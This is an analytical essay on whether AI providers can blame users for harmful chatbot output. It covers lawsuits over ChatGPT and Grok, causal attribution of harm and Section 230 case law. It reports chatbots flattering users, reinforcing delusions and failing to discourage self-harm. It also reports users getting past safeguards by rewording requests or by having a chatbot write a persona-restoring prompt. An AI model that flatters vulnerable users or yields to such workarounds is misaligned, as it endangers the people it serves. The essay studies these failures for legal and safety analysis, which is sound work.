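# Whether "it only reflected the user" can excuse harm from generative systems

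## What the excuse says and who uses it

Generative AI systems, including chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, produce text or images in response to what a person types. When an output does harm, the provider (the company that trains, configures or offers the system) often says that the output only reflected the user's input, so the user is responsible. This is an excuse in the philosophical sense because the provider denies responsibility for the output without defending it, and may well deplore it.

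OpenAI used the excuse in a California court in November 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. According to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company replied that Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to his death. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

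xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further in July 2026 and sued a user. As Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported, xAI accuses Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man already facing criminal charges, of using "misleading prompts" to obtain sexual images of minors and adults from Grok despite its safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful outputs. xAI is itself a defendant elsewhere. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) lists a claim in London and another by the city of Baltimore, both on the theory that the company must answer for what Grok generates.

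The number of such disputes is growing quickly. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, attributes 30 new suits to a single school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe these suits as coordinated and largely identical in wording.

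Providers also give answers that don't blame the user. After a family sued Google over the suicide of a Florida man who had used its Gemini chatbot, the company said that its models generally do well in such conversations but "unfortunately they're not perfect", according to WYSU's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). That statement is about the quality of Google's safeguards. Some defendants argue instead that chatbot output is constitutionally protected speech, a defence that does not depend on who wrote the output.

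### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the excuse runs as follows:

1. The user's input determined the output.
2. So the content is the user's.
3. Whoever supplies a neutral tool does not answer for what other people put into it.
4. The user's choice takes the responsibility away from the provider.

Musk stated the first premise almost word for word in January 2026, after users had found that Grok would undress people in photographs. He wrote that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" but acts only on request, in a post reproduced by Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* (2026). His statement is true but weaker than the premise, because a request does not determine everything in the picture. When somebody asks for a dog on a beach, something other than the user determines the breed, the light and the pose. The excuse holds only if the user's input accounts for whatever makes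 the output harmful.

The second premise is that an output the user caused belongs to the user. xAI applies it in its contract, where users promise to cover the company's losses from claims related to "your User Content or Outputs". Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes the clause. The contract can settle whether xAI or the user pays, but the person shown in an image didn't sign it, so it can't settle for that person who made the image. The premise also appears in Section 230, the 1996 US law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. OpenAI invoked that law against the Raines.

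Comparisons with ordinary objects are usually meant to support the third premise. OutFront Magazine relayed reports that Musk had appeared to endorse an X user's remark that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for offensive writing. OpenAI called ChatGPT "a general-purpose tool" after a fatal shooting at Florida State University (FSU). The accused gunman had consulted the chatbot. A tool is neutral in the relevant sense if it handles lawful and unlawful input alike and adds nothing to what makes the result wrongful, and a pen clearly meets that test. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, rejects the comparison for ChatGPT. He said his prosecutors had told him that if a person had given the same replies, they would charge that person with murder.

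The fourth premise concerns responsibility and can hold even if the others fail. If a chatbot wrote half of a threatening letter, the person who decided to send it might still bear all the blame for sending it. The premise is strongest when the user's choice was free, informed and independent of the system. It is weaker when the user was a child or deluded, or when the chatbot helped bring about the choice.

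Providers also use the excuse to seek different outcomes. OpenAI told the court that Raine's misuse had caused the harm "in whole or in part", which covers both a full excuse, under which the provider owes nothing, and a reduced share of blame. Courts usually reduce the share through comparative fault, a rule that cuts damages in proportion to the injured person's own fault. If a jury put a loss at $1 million and the injured user's fault at 40 percent, the provider would pay $600,000. xAI's suit raises a third possibility, that the provider may have to pay the victims but recovers the money from the user. Techdirt found no sign that Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI, so for now that claim concerns losses that may never arise.

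Legal liability does not always match moral blame. Immunity under Section 230 does not depend on whether a company behaved well, and strict product liability can make a careful manufacturer pay for a dangerous defect. Techdirt's commentary on Harwood shows that one person can judge the two differently. Its author has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do, but finds it "very wrong" for xAI to put the fallout on one man after Musk had publicly joked along with the same use of the tool.

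### Three situations

How much the excuse can do depends heavily on who gets hurt and who meant it.

In Raine's case the user suffered the harm. In such cases the provider is in effect telling a victim, or the victim's family, that the victim caused it. The provider can point to warnings and terms of use, because the injured person had the chance to read them. But the provider is often accused of failing to design for the user's vulnerability.

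If the allegations are true, Harwood deliberately harmed other people. The fourth premise is strongest here, since nobody disputes that a person who sets out to make abusive images is responsible for them. The open question is whether the provider is also responsible. The people in the photographs wrote no prompts and accepted no terms, so no fault of theirs can reduce what anyone owes them. Users also differ in how much they had to do to get the output. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* compares the case with a 2024 suit in which Microsoft accused a cybercrime ring of stealing access keys and hacking an image generator. xAI says Harwood kept rewording his requests, and there is no evidence that he hacked anything.

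Sometimes the user is both victim and wrongdoer. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that Soelberg was already mentally unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", as Fortune (2025) reported. His own estate sued later that month. According to the Daily Journal (2026), the state suit centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal suit on whether it contributed to the suicide. The suits share many facts, but the excuse that "the user chose this" refers to a third person's crime in the mother's case and to the dead man's own act in the son's. In both, the plaintiffs reply that the chatbot had helped to derange the person making the choice.

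A case of this mixed kind need not involve violence. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman alleges that the chatbot encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients.

### What goes into an output

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the provider first adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge quantities of text. The provider then adjusts them so that the model answers as the provider wants, including by refusing dangerous requests. An ordinary conversation does not change the weights.

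When somebody sends a message, the model receives it as the last part of a longer text. At the top stands the system prompt, instructions from the provider that the user normally does not see. Then comes the conversation history, which contains the model's own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, and in some products notes saved from previous chats. From all this the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In symbols, the probability of a reply *y* made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

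$$P(y \mid s,h,u)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid s,h,u,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where *θ* stands for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *h* for the history and *u* for the new message. The user writes *u* and part of *h*. The provider sets *θ* and *s*. Most image generators work differently inside, refining random noise step by step under the guidance of the prompt, but their weights come from training too.

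The provider can add safeguards at any of these points by training refusals into the weights, writing rules into the system prompt, running separate filters over the message or the finished output, or checking a user's age beforehand.

When Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, people traced them to different parts of the system. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council blamed "the prompts Musk put in a few days ago", which would be *s*, in a post quoted in Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025). Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", according to PolitiFact. xAI later apologised and blamed a system update. Musk's explanation comes closest to the excuse, but it still implicates the provider, because a model gets its compliance from its provider. Compliance is closely related to sycophancy,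 a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, had a reputation for sycophancy.

### What a court ruling settles

Most of these disputes are civil claims, in which a plaintiff (a person, an estate, or sometimes a state) asks for money or for an order that the defendant change its conduct. The common grounds are negligence (failure to take reasonable care), product liability (for a defective design or a missing warning), wrongful death, and breach of consumer protection law. Uthmeier, however, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, while acknowledging that he did not know whether the company was criminally liable.

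A civil case begins with a complaint, which contains only allegations. The defendant may respond with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. If it would, the case continues and the two sides exchange evidence. A jury or judge normally doesn't decide what happened or give a verdict until trial. A settlement can end the case at any stage without such a decision.

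News coverage often blurs these stages. In a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, Judge Anne Conway declined at the motion-to-dismiss stage to accept that chatbot output is protected speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed some of the claims and made no finding that a chatbot had caused anyone's death. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the claims brought by Soelberg's estate proceed. According to Courthouse News, he was deciding whether the federal case should wait for the one in state court, not what part ChatGPT played in the deaths.

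A defence filing, such as OpenAI's answer to the Raines, is no more conclusive than a complaint, because each sets out one side's position. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint used "selective portions" of the boy's chats. OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

### The case for the excuse

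The best independent defence of the excuse concerns the Florida State shooting of April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, alleges in federal court that ChatGPT gave the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, information about guns, busy times at the student union and which shootings attract attention. Brown (2026) replies in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that each of these questions is ordinary on its own. People ask when a campus is crowded for many reasons, and people who research mass shootings include academics, journalists and those trying to prevent them. By Joshi's own account, Ikner also talked about homework, exercise, clothes and dating with ChatGPT, which advised him to see a therapist and twice referred him to a suicide hotline.

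Brown argues that a dangerous pattern is easy to see after the shooting, when the relevant lines lie side by side, but that beforehand they may be scattered over separate sessions among hundreds of harmless exchanges. OpenAI also argues, in asking the court to dismiss the case, that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Brown adds that a basic web search would have turned up the same facts, so a refusal would have stopped nothing.

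Another argument appeals to autonomy. Adults are generally free to ask about weapons, violence or suicide without giving their reasons, and in return they are responsible for what they do with the replies. A provider that screens everyone's motives takes away that freedom so that it doesn't have to rely on users to act responsibly.

Finally, designing for the worst user burdens everyone else. If ChatGPT refused whole topics, it would be less useful to people with good reasons to ask, and Brown expects that companies facing liability for murder would report anyone who mentioned guns or mental health. Invented but plausible numbers show why this worry is serious. Suppose a service has 300 million users, one in ten million is planning an attack, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags one in ten thousand innocent users. The police would receive 30 true reports and about 30,000 false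 ones, each of which could send officers to the door of someone who had done nothing.

These arguments are strongest where a chatbot gives public facts in reply to innocent-looking questions, and much weaker where it makes something to order. No web search would have returned the reports about the stalked woman, which, according to her complaint, the man could produce "at a volume and speed that would not otherwise have been possible". Providers also sometimes know more about a user than these arguments suggest. OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account before the British Columbia shootings, and The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had considered alerting the police but the company decided against it. Brown admits that nobody outside the Ikner case knows whether ChatGPT retained any memory of Ikner's earlier conversations when he began the later ones. If it did, the argument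 from limited context is much weaker.

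## How far a system's output comes from the user

The excuse's first premise is that the user's input determined the output. Taken literally, this is false of most chatbots. The same message sent twice can get two different replies, because the software picks tokens partly at random. A provider can nearly eliminate the randomness, but even then the message gets much the same reply only if everything else that affects the output stays the same.

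A more reasonable version of the premise is about chances. Call the set of harmful replies *H*. With *s* for the system prompt, *h* for the history, *u* for the user's new message and *θ* for the weights, as before, the chance of a harmful reply is

$$P(H \mid s,h,u)=\sum_{y\in H} P_\theta(y \mid s,h,u)$$

Of these, the user controls only *u* and part of *h*. The claim that a harmful output "only reflected the user" then means that this number was high because of *u* and would have been about as high with any other reasonable system.

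### Two counterfactual tests

One way to test how much of an output comes from the user is to give the same words to different systems. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a threatening letter. Any model that does the job will return the same threat, so the threat came from the user. Suppose instead that somebody writes that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radiator. One model might suggest talking to a doctor, while another offers to help decode the messages. Since the user wrote the same thing to both, his words can't explain why only one reply was dangerous.

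The opposite check is to give the same system different words. The model that offered to decode the messages might respond sensibly to users who don't mention radiators. If so, the user's words do affect what this model produces.

Often both changes matter, and then it is hard to say how much of the harm is due to each. Some invented figures, given as harmful replies per 1,000 messages, illustrate why.

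| | With safeguard | Without safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 1 | 2 |
| Distressed message | 20 | 200 |

The number of harmful replies rises by 199 from the top left to the bottom right. The distressed message alone adds 19 and the missing safeguard alone adds 1. The other 179 occur only when a distressed message goes to a system without the safeguard. The provider's lawyer could truthfully say that a neutral message would have avoided 198 of the 200 harmful replies, and the plaintiff's lawyer could truthfully say that the safeguard would have avoided 180. Those two numbers add up to far more than 200 because most of the harmful replies needed both causes.

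Game theorists have a standard way of dividing a jointly produced result, the Shapley value. It works out how much each party adds when it comes first and when it comes second, and takes the average:

$$\text{user}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(20-1)+(200-2)\big]=108.5$$

$$\text{design}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2-1)+(200-20)\big]=90.5$$

Each party gets its own separate effect plus half of the 179.

This split measures causal contribution, not blame. The method divides the 179 equally because it treats the two factors alike, regardless of who is behind them. If the distressed messages came from would-be poisoners and the four figures stayed the same, the user's share would still be 108.5, although few people would judge a poisoner and a person in distress alike. The calculation also leaves out who could have foreseen the combination and what preventing it would have required.

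The result also depends on the starting point. Someone who treats the missing safeguard as a given looks only at the right-hand column, where harmful replies rise from 2 to 200 and only the message changes, so the user seems to have caused the whole increase. Much of the excuse's appeal comes from this choice of starting point, because people notice what the user typed and take the system's design for granted. But the same distressed message adds 198 harmful replies without the safeguard and 19 with it, so the size of the user's effect also depends on the design.

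### Why a model mirrors its user

Providers usually refine a chatbot through preference training. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The provider trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that its replies score highly on the reward model. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, agreement scores higher and becomes more common, so the process can produce flattery even if nobody intends it.

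*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides the classic evidence that raters favor replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described pairs of replies in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic by 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had chosen. The model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of new choices. All else being equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs.

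Newer work makes the pull toward agreement look weaker and less consistent. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claims. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies, the winner was the more agreeable reply in 28.4 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8 percent. The rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. The datasets differed most where agreement was unwarranted. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. The researchers did not train models on these ratings, but the contrast suggests that a provider's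 choice of raters affects how much flattery it rewards.

A provider can also let another model do the grading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on 20 such sets of instructions, and on 20 opposite sets. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases and the second in 36.9 percent. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to show one. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. A provider can therefore accidentally train a model to flatter users this way, though the experiment doesn't show how often that happens.

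A provider that says its system merely mirrors the user is describing a behavior that its own training produced. The benchmark *Syco-bench* measures mirroring by how far a model's position moves when the user takes a different one, and the models it covers differ substantially. A provider can also change how much its system mirrors users from one version to the next, as OpenAI did with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that it later rolled back.

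People and models often respond differently to the same words. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had answered yes. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of those cases. The human figure is zero by construction, so the size of the gap means little, but the posts clearly didn't force an approving reply.

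### The same words, different models

Researchers have now run the first counterfactual test many times, using conversations about delusions and suicide. An early example is Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the model Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each. In the 2025 results reported there, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 points for safety and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

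The seeker responds to what the tested model writes, so two models face the same character but soon receive different messages. The choice of character also matters. Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with the simulated users in Hua's *AI induced psychosis* (2025). Hua concluded that this model was susceptible to one type of persona and not to others.

A fixed script avoids the first problem. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 daily messages from a stressed, isolated and sleep-deprived man who gradually becomes psychotic. They sent the same messages to 15 models, and four trained psychology students rated when each model began to treat the man's experiences as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Claude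 Sonnet 4 and one other model never did. Versions from one company also differed, as Claude Sonnet 4's successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so on day 6.

Each model went through the script only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. Earlier recognition was not always better, since Sterna and colleagues considered Claude Haiku 4.5 too quick to treat the man as ill. Recognising the problem also did not guarantee a protective reply. GPT-5.1 Instant settled into treating it as a clinical matter by day 21 but never advised the man to take a break from the chatbot.

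*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about real users. Eighteen people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm had given researchers their chat logs. For each test, the researchers gave a model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and let it write the next reply. They then left that reply out of the conversation and moved on to the user's next real message, so every model answered the same user messages. Another model graded the replies for delusional content, such as endorsing an impossible belief or claiming to be conscious.

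GPT-4o gave delusional replies in 50.3 percent of the relevant tests, GPT-5.4 in 15.6 percent, and a version of Grok 4.20 in about 70 percent. The rate in the original conversations was 86.2 percent, but this isn't a fair comparison because the researchers had selected passages in which the chatbot behaved badly. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts and saved memories that the tests lacked. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 avoids both problems, and the older model gave delusional replies to the same messages about three times as often.

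A flaw that all providers share is still a flaw in their systems. A provider could object that every chatbot had the problem at the time and that safer models came later. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested the models of the day with 12-step delusional conversations and concluded that all of them had the potential to feed psychosis. This gives the objection some support, because a failure common to every system makes the user's words look more like the cause. But the relevant comparison is with what a provider could have built, and OpenAI already had a model that did better than GPT-4o on this point. The older GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional replies in 32.3 percent of the *DelusionEval* tests. It was not a safe model overall, however, and discouraged self-harm or violence in only 13.2 percent of the tests that called for it, against 63.2 percent for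 GPT-5.4.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) varied both the users' words and the model in *Lost in Delusion*, the closest real counterpart to the invented table. They created 30 simulated users, each in two versions. Both versions became more and more distressed, but only one made the distress part of a delusion, for instance that self-harm had a spiritual purpose. Each of the six models confirmed delusional ideas in under 6 percent of replies to the version without the delusion. When the delusion was present, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed below 5 percent, but Llama-3.3-70B rose to 41 percent and three smaller models to between 53 and 61 percent.

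Here the delusional framing was harmless with two of the models and disastrous with three. A provider of one of those three could correctly say that the trouble began with what the user wrote, but the same words caused hardly any trouble with the other two models. The models could also detect the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it first, they rated it as at least moderate in 88 percent or more of the delusional messages near the end of the conversations, but the weaker models didn't turn that assessment into a suitable reply.

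A provider can influence this without retraining the model. Aquilina and colleagues had the four weaker models check for delusional beliefs and draft guidance for themselves before replying, and the models then confirmed fewer delusions. But the check was unreliable, and one model missed 80 percent of the delusional messages. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that simulated conversations drifted much less towards delusion when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score for delusional language.

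The newest comparisons still show differences between current products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave four chatbots the same opening message from a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described the girl's wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and moved on to distractions, without referring her to anyone. These are individual conversations, so they don't show how common such differences are.

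Test results may not carry over to the product that people use. Researchers usually test models through an API, the interface for programmers, rather than through the app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the two in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. When they tested the same API two months later, one model's behaviour had completely reversed. A court may therefore learn little from a test of today's ChatGPT about the version a particular user had.

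### The same model, different words

Providers are right that users can shift a model's output a great deal, for example by persisting. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users told chatbots that they intended to treat themselves and asked for medical guidance. The first reply was unsafe in 26.4 percent of 4,000 conversations, and after one follow-up message the share rose to 63.0 percent. This helps a provider such as xAI, which alleges that Harwood kept rewording his requests until Grok complied. A person who keeps asking after a refusal has done more to bring about the output than someone who gets it on the first attempt.

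How often an unsafe reply followed a safe first one varied widely by model. It happened in 24.4 percent of such conversations with Grok 4.3 and 96.2 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a single follow-up question gets past a safeguard, it is hard to argue that the user overcame serious resistance.

Users can also make a chatbot's reply safer. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a user mentions suicide and then keeps refusing the suggestion to seek help. On average, the chatbots kept suggesting help for 1.26 more refusals when users said they intended to kill themselves than when they expressed vaguer thoughts of death. So a chatbot may respond less protectively to somebody who hints than to somebody who states a plan, and people in trouble don't always state their plans.

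Long conversations shift the output in the other direction. In the *DelusionEval* tests, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the failure rate rose to 41.1 percent. Roughly half of those added messages came from a chatbot, though providers can fairly point out that the user kept talking for so long.

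### Who wrote the conversation

After the first exchange, the user's input becomes harder to separate from the model's output. The model responds partly to its own earlier words, which may also have changed what the user writes.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure both effects in 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model marked every message that endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how earlier delusional messages affected the odds of another one. For the chatbot's messages, their model has roughly this form:

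$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user}}+\beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the chatbot's next message endorses a delusion. The user's *z* rises whenever the user sends a delusional message and then fades, and the chatbot's *z* does the same for its own messages. Each *β* measures how strongly the corresponding *z* affects *p*.

The user had a much stronger immediate influence on the chatbot than the chatbot had on itself (*β* of 5.68 against 1.25). But the user's influence halved in about half a turn, while the chatbot's took two and a half turns to halve. Averaged over whole conversations, the user's earlier messages multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by about 1.3 and the chatbot's own earlier messages by about 3. In these logs, users tended to start the delusional exchanges, which the chatbots then tended to keep going.

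Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots "simply echo" their users without affecting them. Their model fit the logs significantly worse when they left out the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence against a pure echo but doesn't prove it wrong, because something outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, could have made a person's messages more delusional at just the times when the chatbot's were. The 19 people had offered their logs to a study of chatbot harm, so they don't represent users in general.

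An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, but Cheng and colleagues tested a milder influence. They randomly assigned 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that wasn't. After eight turns, the sycophantic chatbot's group felt about 25 percent more in the right, was about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and rated the chatbot's replies as better. The study measured intentions in fairly minor conflicts and can't show what flattery does to someone who is seriously ill, but it does show that a chatbot can change the view a user brings to the next message.

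Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user ahead of a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. In a system with memory, the facts in such a profile come from the user, but the provider's software selects which ones to save and when to give them to the model. That selection itself seems to increase sycophancy, since *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that systems that condense past chats into memories were more sycophantic than models that received the old chats in full. Personalisation does not always have this effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found no increase in sycophancy from user context in GPT-5.1.

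A chatbot can help write even its own custom instructions, which seem like the clearest case of user control because the user deliberately tells the chatbot how to behave. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wanted to preserve a chatbot's romantic personality despite its safeguards. The user asked the chatbot to write a text that would bring the personality back, then pasted that text at the start of one new conversation after another, revising it along the way.

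## Whose content it is under Section 230

The excuse's second premise is that an output the user caused belongs to the user. In the United States, a provider can try to use that premise as a legal defence under Section 230, which Congress wrote in 1996 for services that carry other people's messages. The defence works only if somebody else supplied the information, so a court considering it for a chatbot has to decide whose words the reply contains.

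### The text of the law

Under 47 U.S.C. 230(c)(1), a court may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Section 230(f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

To use the Section 230 defence, a company has to show that it runs an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. Almost any website counts as an interactive computer service, because the term covers any service that lets many people connect to a server. A libel claim treats the company as a publisher, though a claim about a dangerous design may not. AI companies have the most trouble showing that the information came from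 someone else. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, Section 230 protects Facebook's owner, Meta, because the user supplied the libel, but if a chatbot generates the libel, its provider has to show that someone else supplied it.

The words "in part" make this harder because two parties can be responsible for the same information. A company that shares responsibility with a user is a content provider too. So even if the second premise is true and the output is the user's, Section 230 doesn't apply when the output is also the company's.

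Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, as Tran (2026) notes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*.

### Material contribution and neutral tools

Courts usually decide whether a company shares responsibility for content by asking if it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. To use the site, they had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. Fair housing groups argued that these questions broke housing discrimination laws. The court refused to apply Section 230 to the required answers because the site had demanded the information that allegedly made the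 profiles unlawful.

The site also had a box for "Additional Comments", where some users wrote discriminatory remarks. The court protected the company from liability for those remarks. Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the invitation to write was generic and didn't push anyone towards illegal content. Section 230 can therefore cover one part of a web page and not another.

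A company keeps Section 230's protection if it edits a text without contributing to its illegality, such as by correcting the spelling in a libellous post. But the Roommates.com court gave the example of an editor who removes the word "not" from a message saying that somebody did not steal an artwork. Although the edit is only one word, it turns an innocent message into a libel, so the editor can be held liable.

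The court also said that a company may offer "neutral tools". Its example was an ordinary search engine used to look for a "white roommate". The search engine treats that query like any other and adds nothing discriminatory to it. In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, the law professor Eric Goldman complains that the opinion used the phrase five times without defining it, and that no tool is really neutral. His complaint matters for AI because a company can call almost any software neutral by pointing out that it runs the same way for everyone.

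Two other appeals show how much a company's own conduct matters. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), someone had created a fake dating profile of an actress, partly by picking answers from the site's questionnaire. The Ninth Circuit protected the site because the impostor had chosen every answer. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold confidential telephone records that outside researchers had obtained. The company said correctly that the records came from others, but the Tenth Circuit held it responsible because it had solicited orders for such records and paid the researchers to get them. The court wrote that a company is responsible if it "specifically encourages" the development of what is offensive about the content.

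Judges still use the Accusearch wording. In August 2025 the Second Circuit applied it to EZ Lynk, whose system let drivers install software that defeats their cars' emission controls. According to Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the court relied on allegations that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers of this software and worked with them. Goldman objects that other people wrote the software and that all app stores work with developers. If the ruling is right, an AI company that sought users who wanted unlawful outputs could lose Section 230 immunity even if those users supplied every harmful word.

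A chatbot produces new text in response to what users type, whereas the comments box on Roommates.com displayed what they had typed. The input boxes themselves look a lot alike, since both are empty and let users type anything.

### Advertisements that Meta's AI helped to write

Federal judges in California have applied the test to generative AI in suits over fraudulent advertisements. Andrew Forrest, an Australian billionaire, sued Meta because scammers had used his name and likeness to sell fake investments on Facebook. A state court dismissed his complaint in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. He amended it, and Meta moved the case to federal court. In June 2024, Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss several of the claims.

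Forrest alleged that scammers gave Meta only "basic material", and that Meta's software determined what the finished advertisements looked like, partly with generative AI. Pitts held that this raised a factual dispute over whether Meta's tools were neutral or had contributed to the parts of the advertisements that were illegal. He acknowledged that Forrest "does not clearly allege how Meta's ad tools work". Goldman thinks a stricter judge would have made Forrest specify what Meta had added. Pitts instead put the burden on Meta, because Section 230 is a defence and Meta had to show that the complaint left no room for doubt.

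Meta may now have difficulty meeting that burden. Goldman reports that in August 2026 the judge found that it had failed to preserve data about how its tools had altered the advertisements, and called this "gross negligence". Where the records for an advertisement are incomplete, the court will presume that Meta used every alteration its software had prepared for it. A provider that wants to blame the user for a text evidently needs to keep logs of how the text was produced.

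*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, went further. The plaintiffs had lost money on shares in a Chinese education company after clicking on advertisements for investment groups. They alleged that the scammers had used three of Meta's tools. One set the format and layout of an advertisement, one recombined the advertiser's own pictures and text, and one, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and make new images. In their complaint, the plaintiffs counted at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring one Bank of America strategist.

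Meta replied that the tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided all the objectionable content. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed. Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that Seeborg distinguished between structuring the information users provide, which Section 230 protects, and creating the information, which it doesn't.

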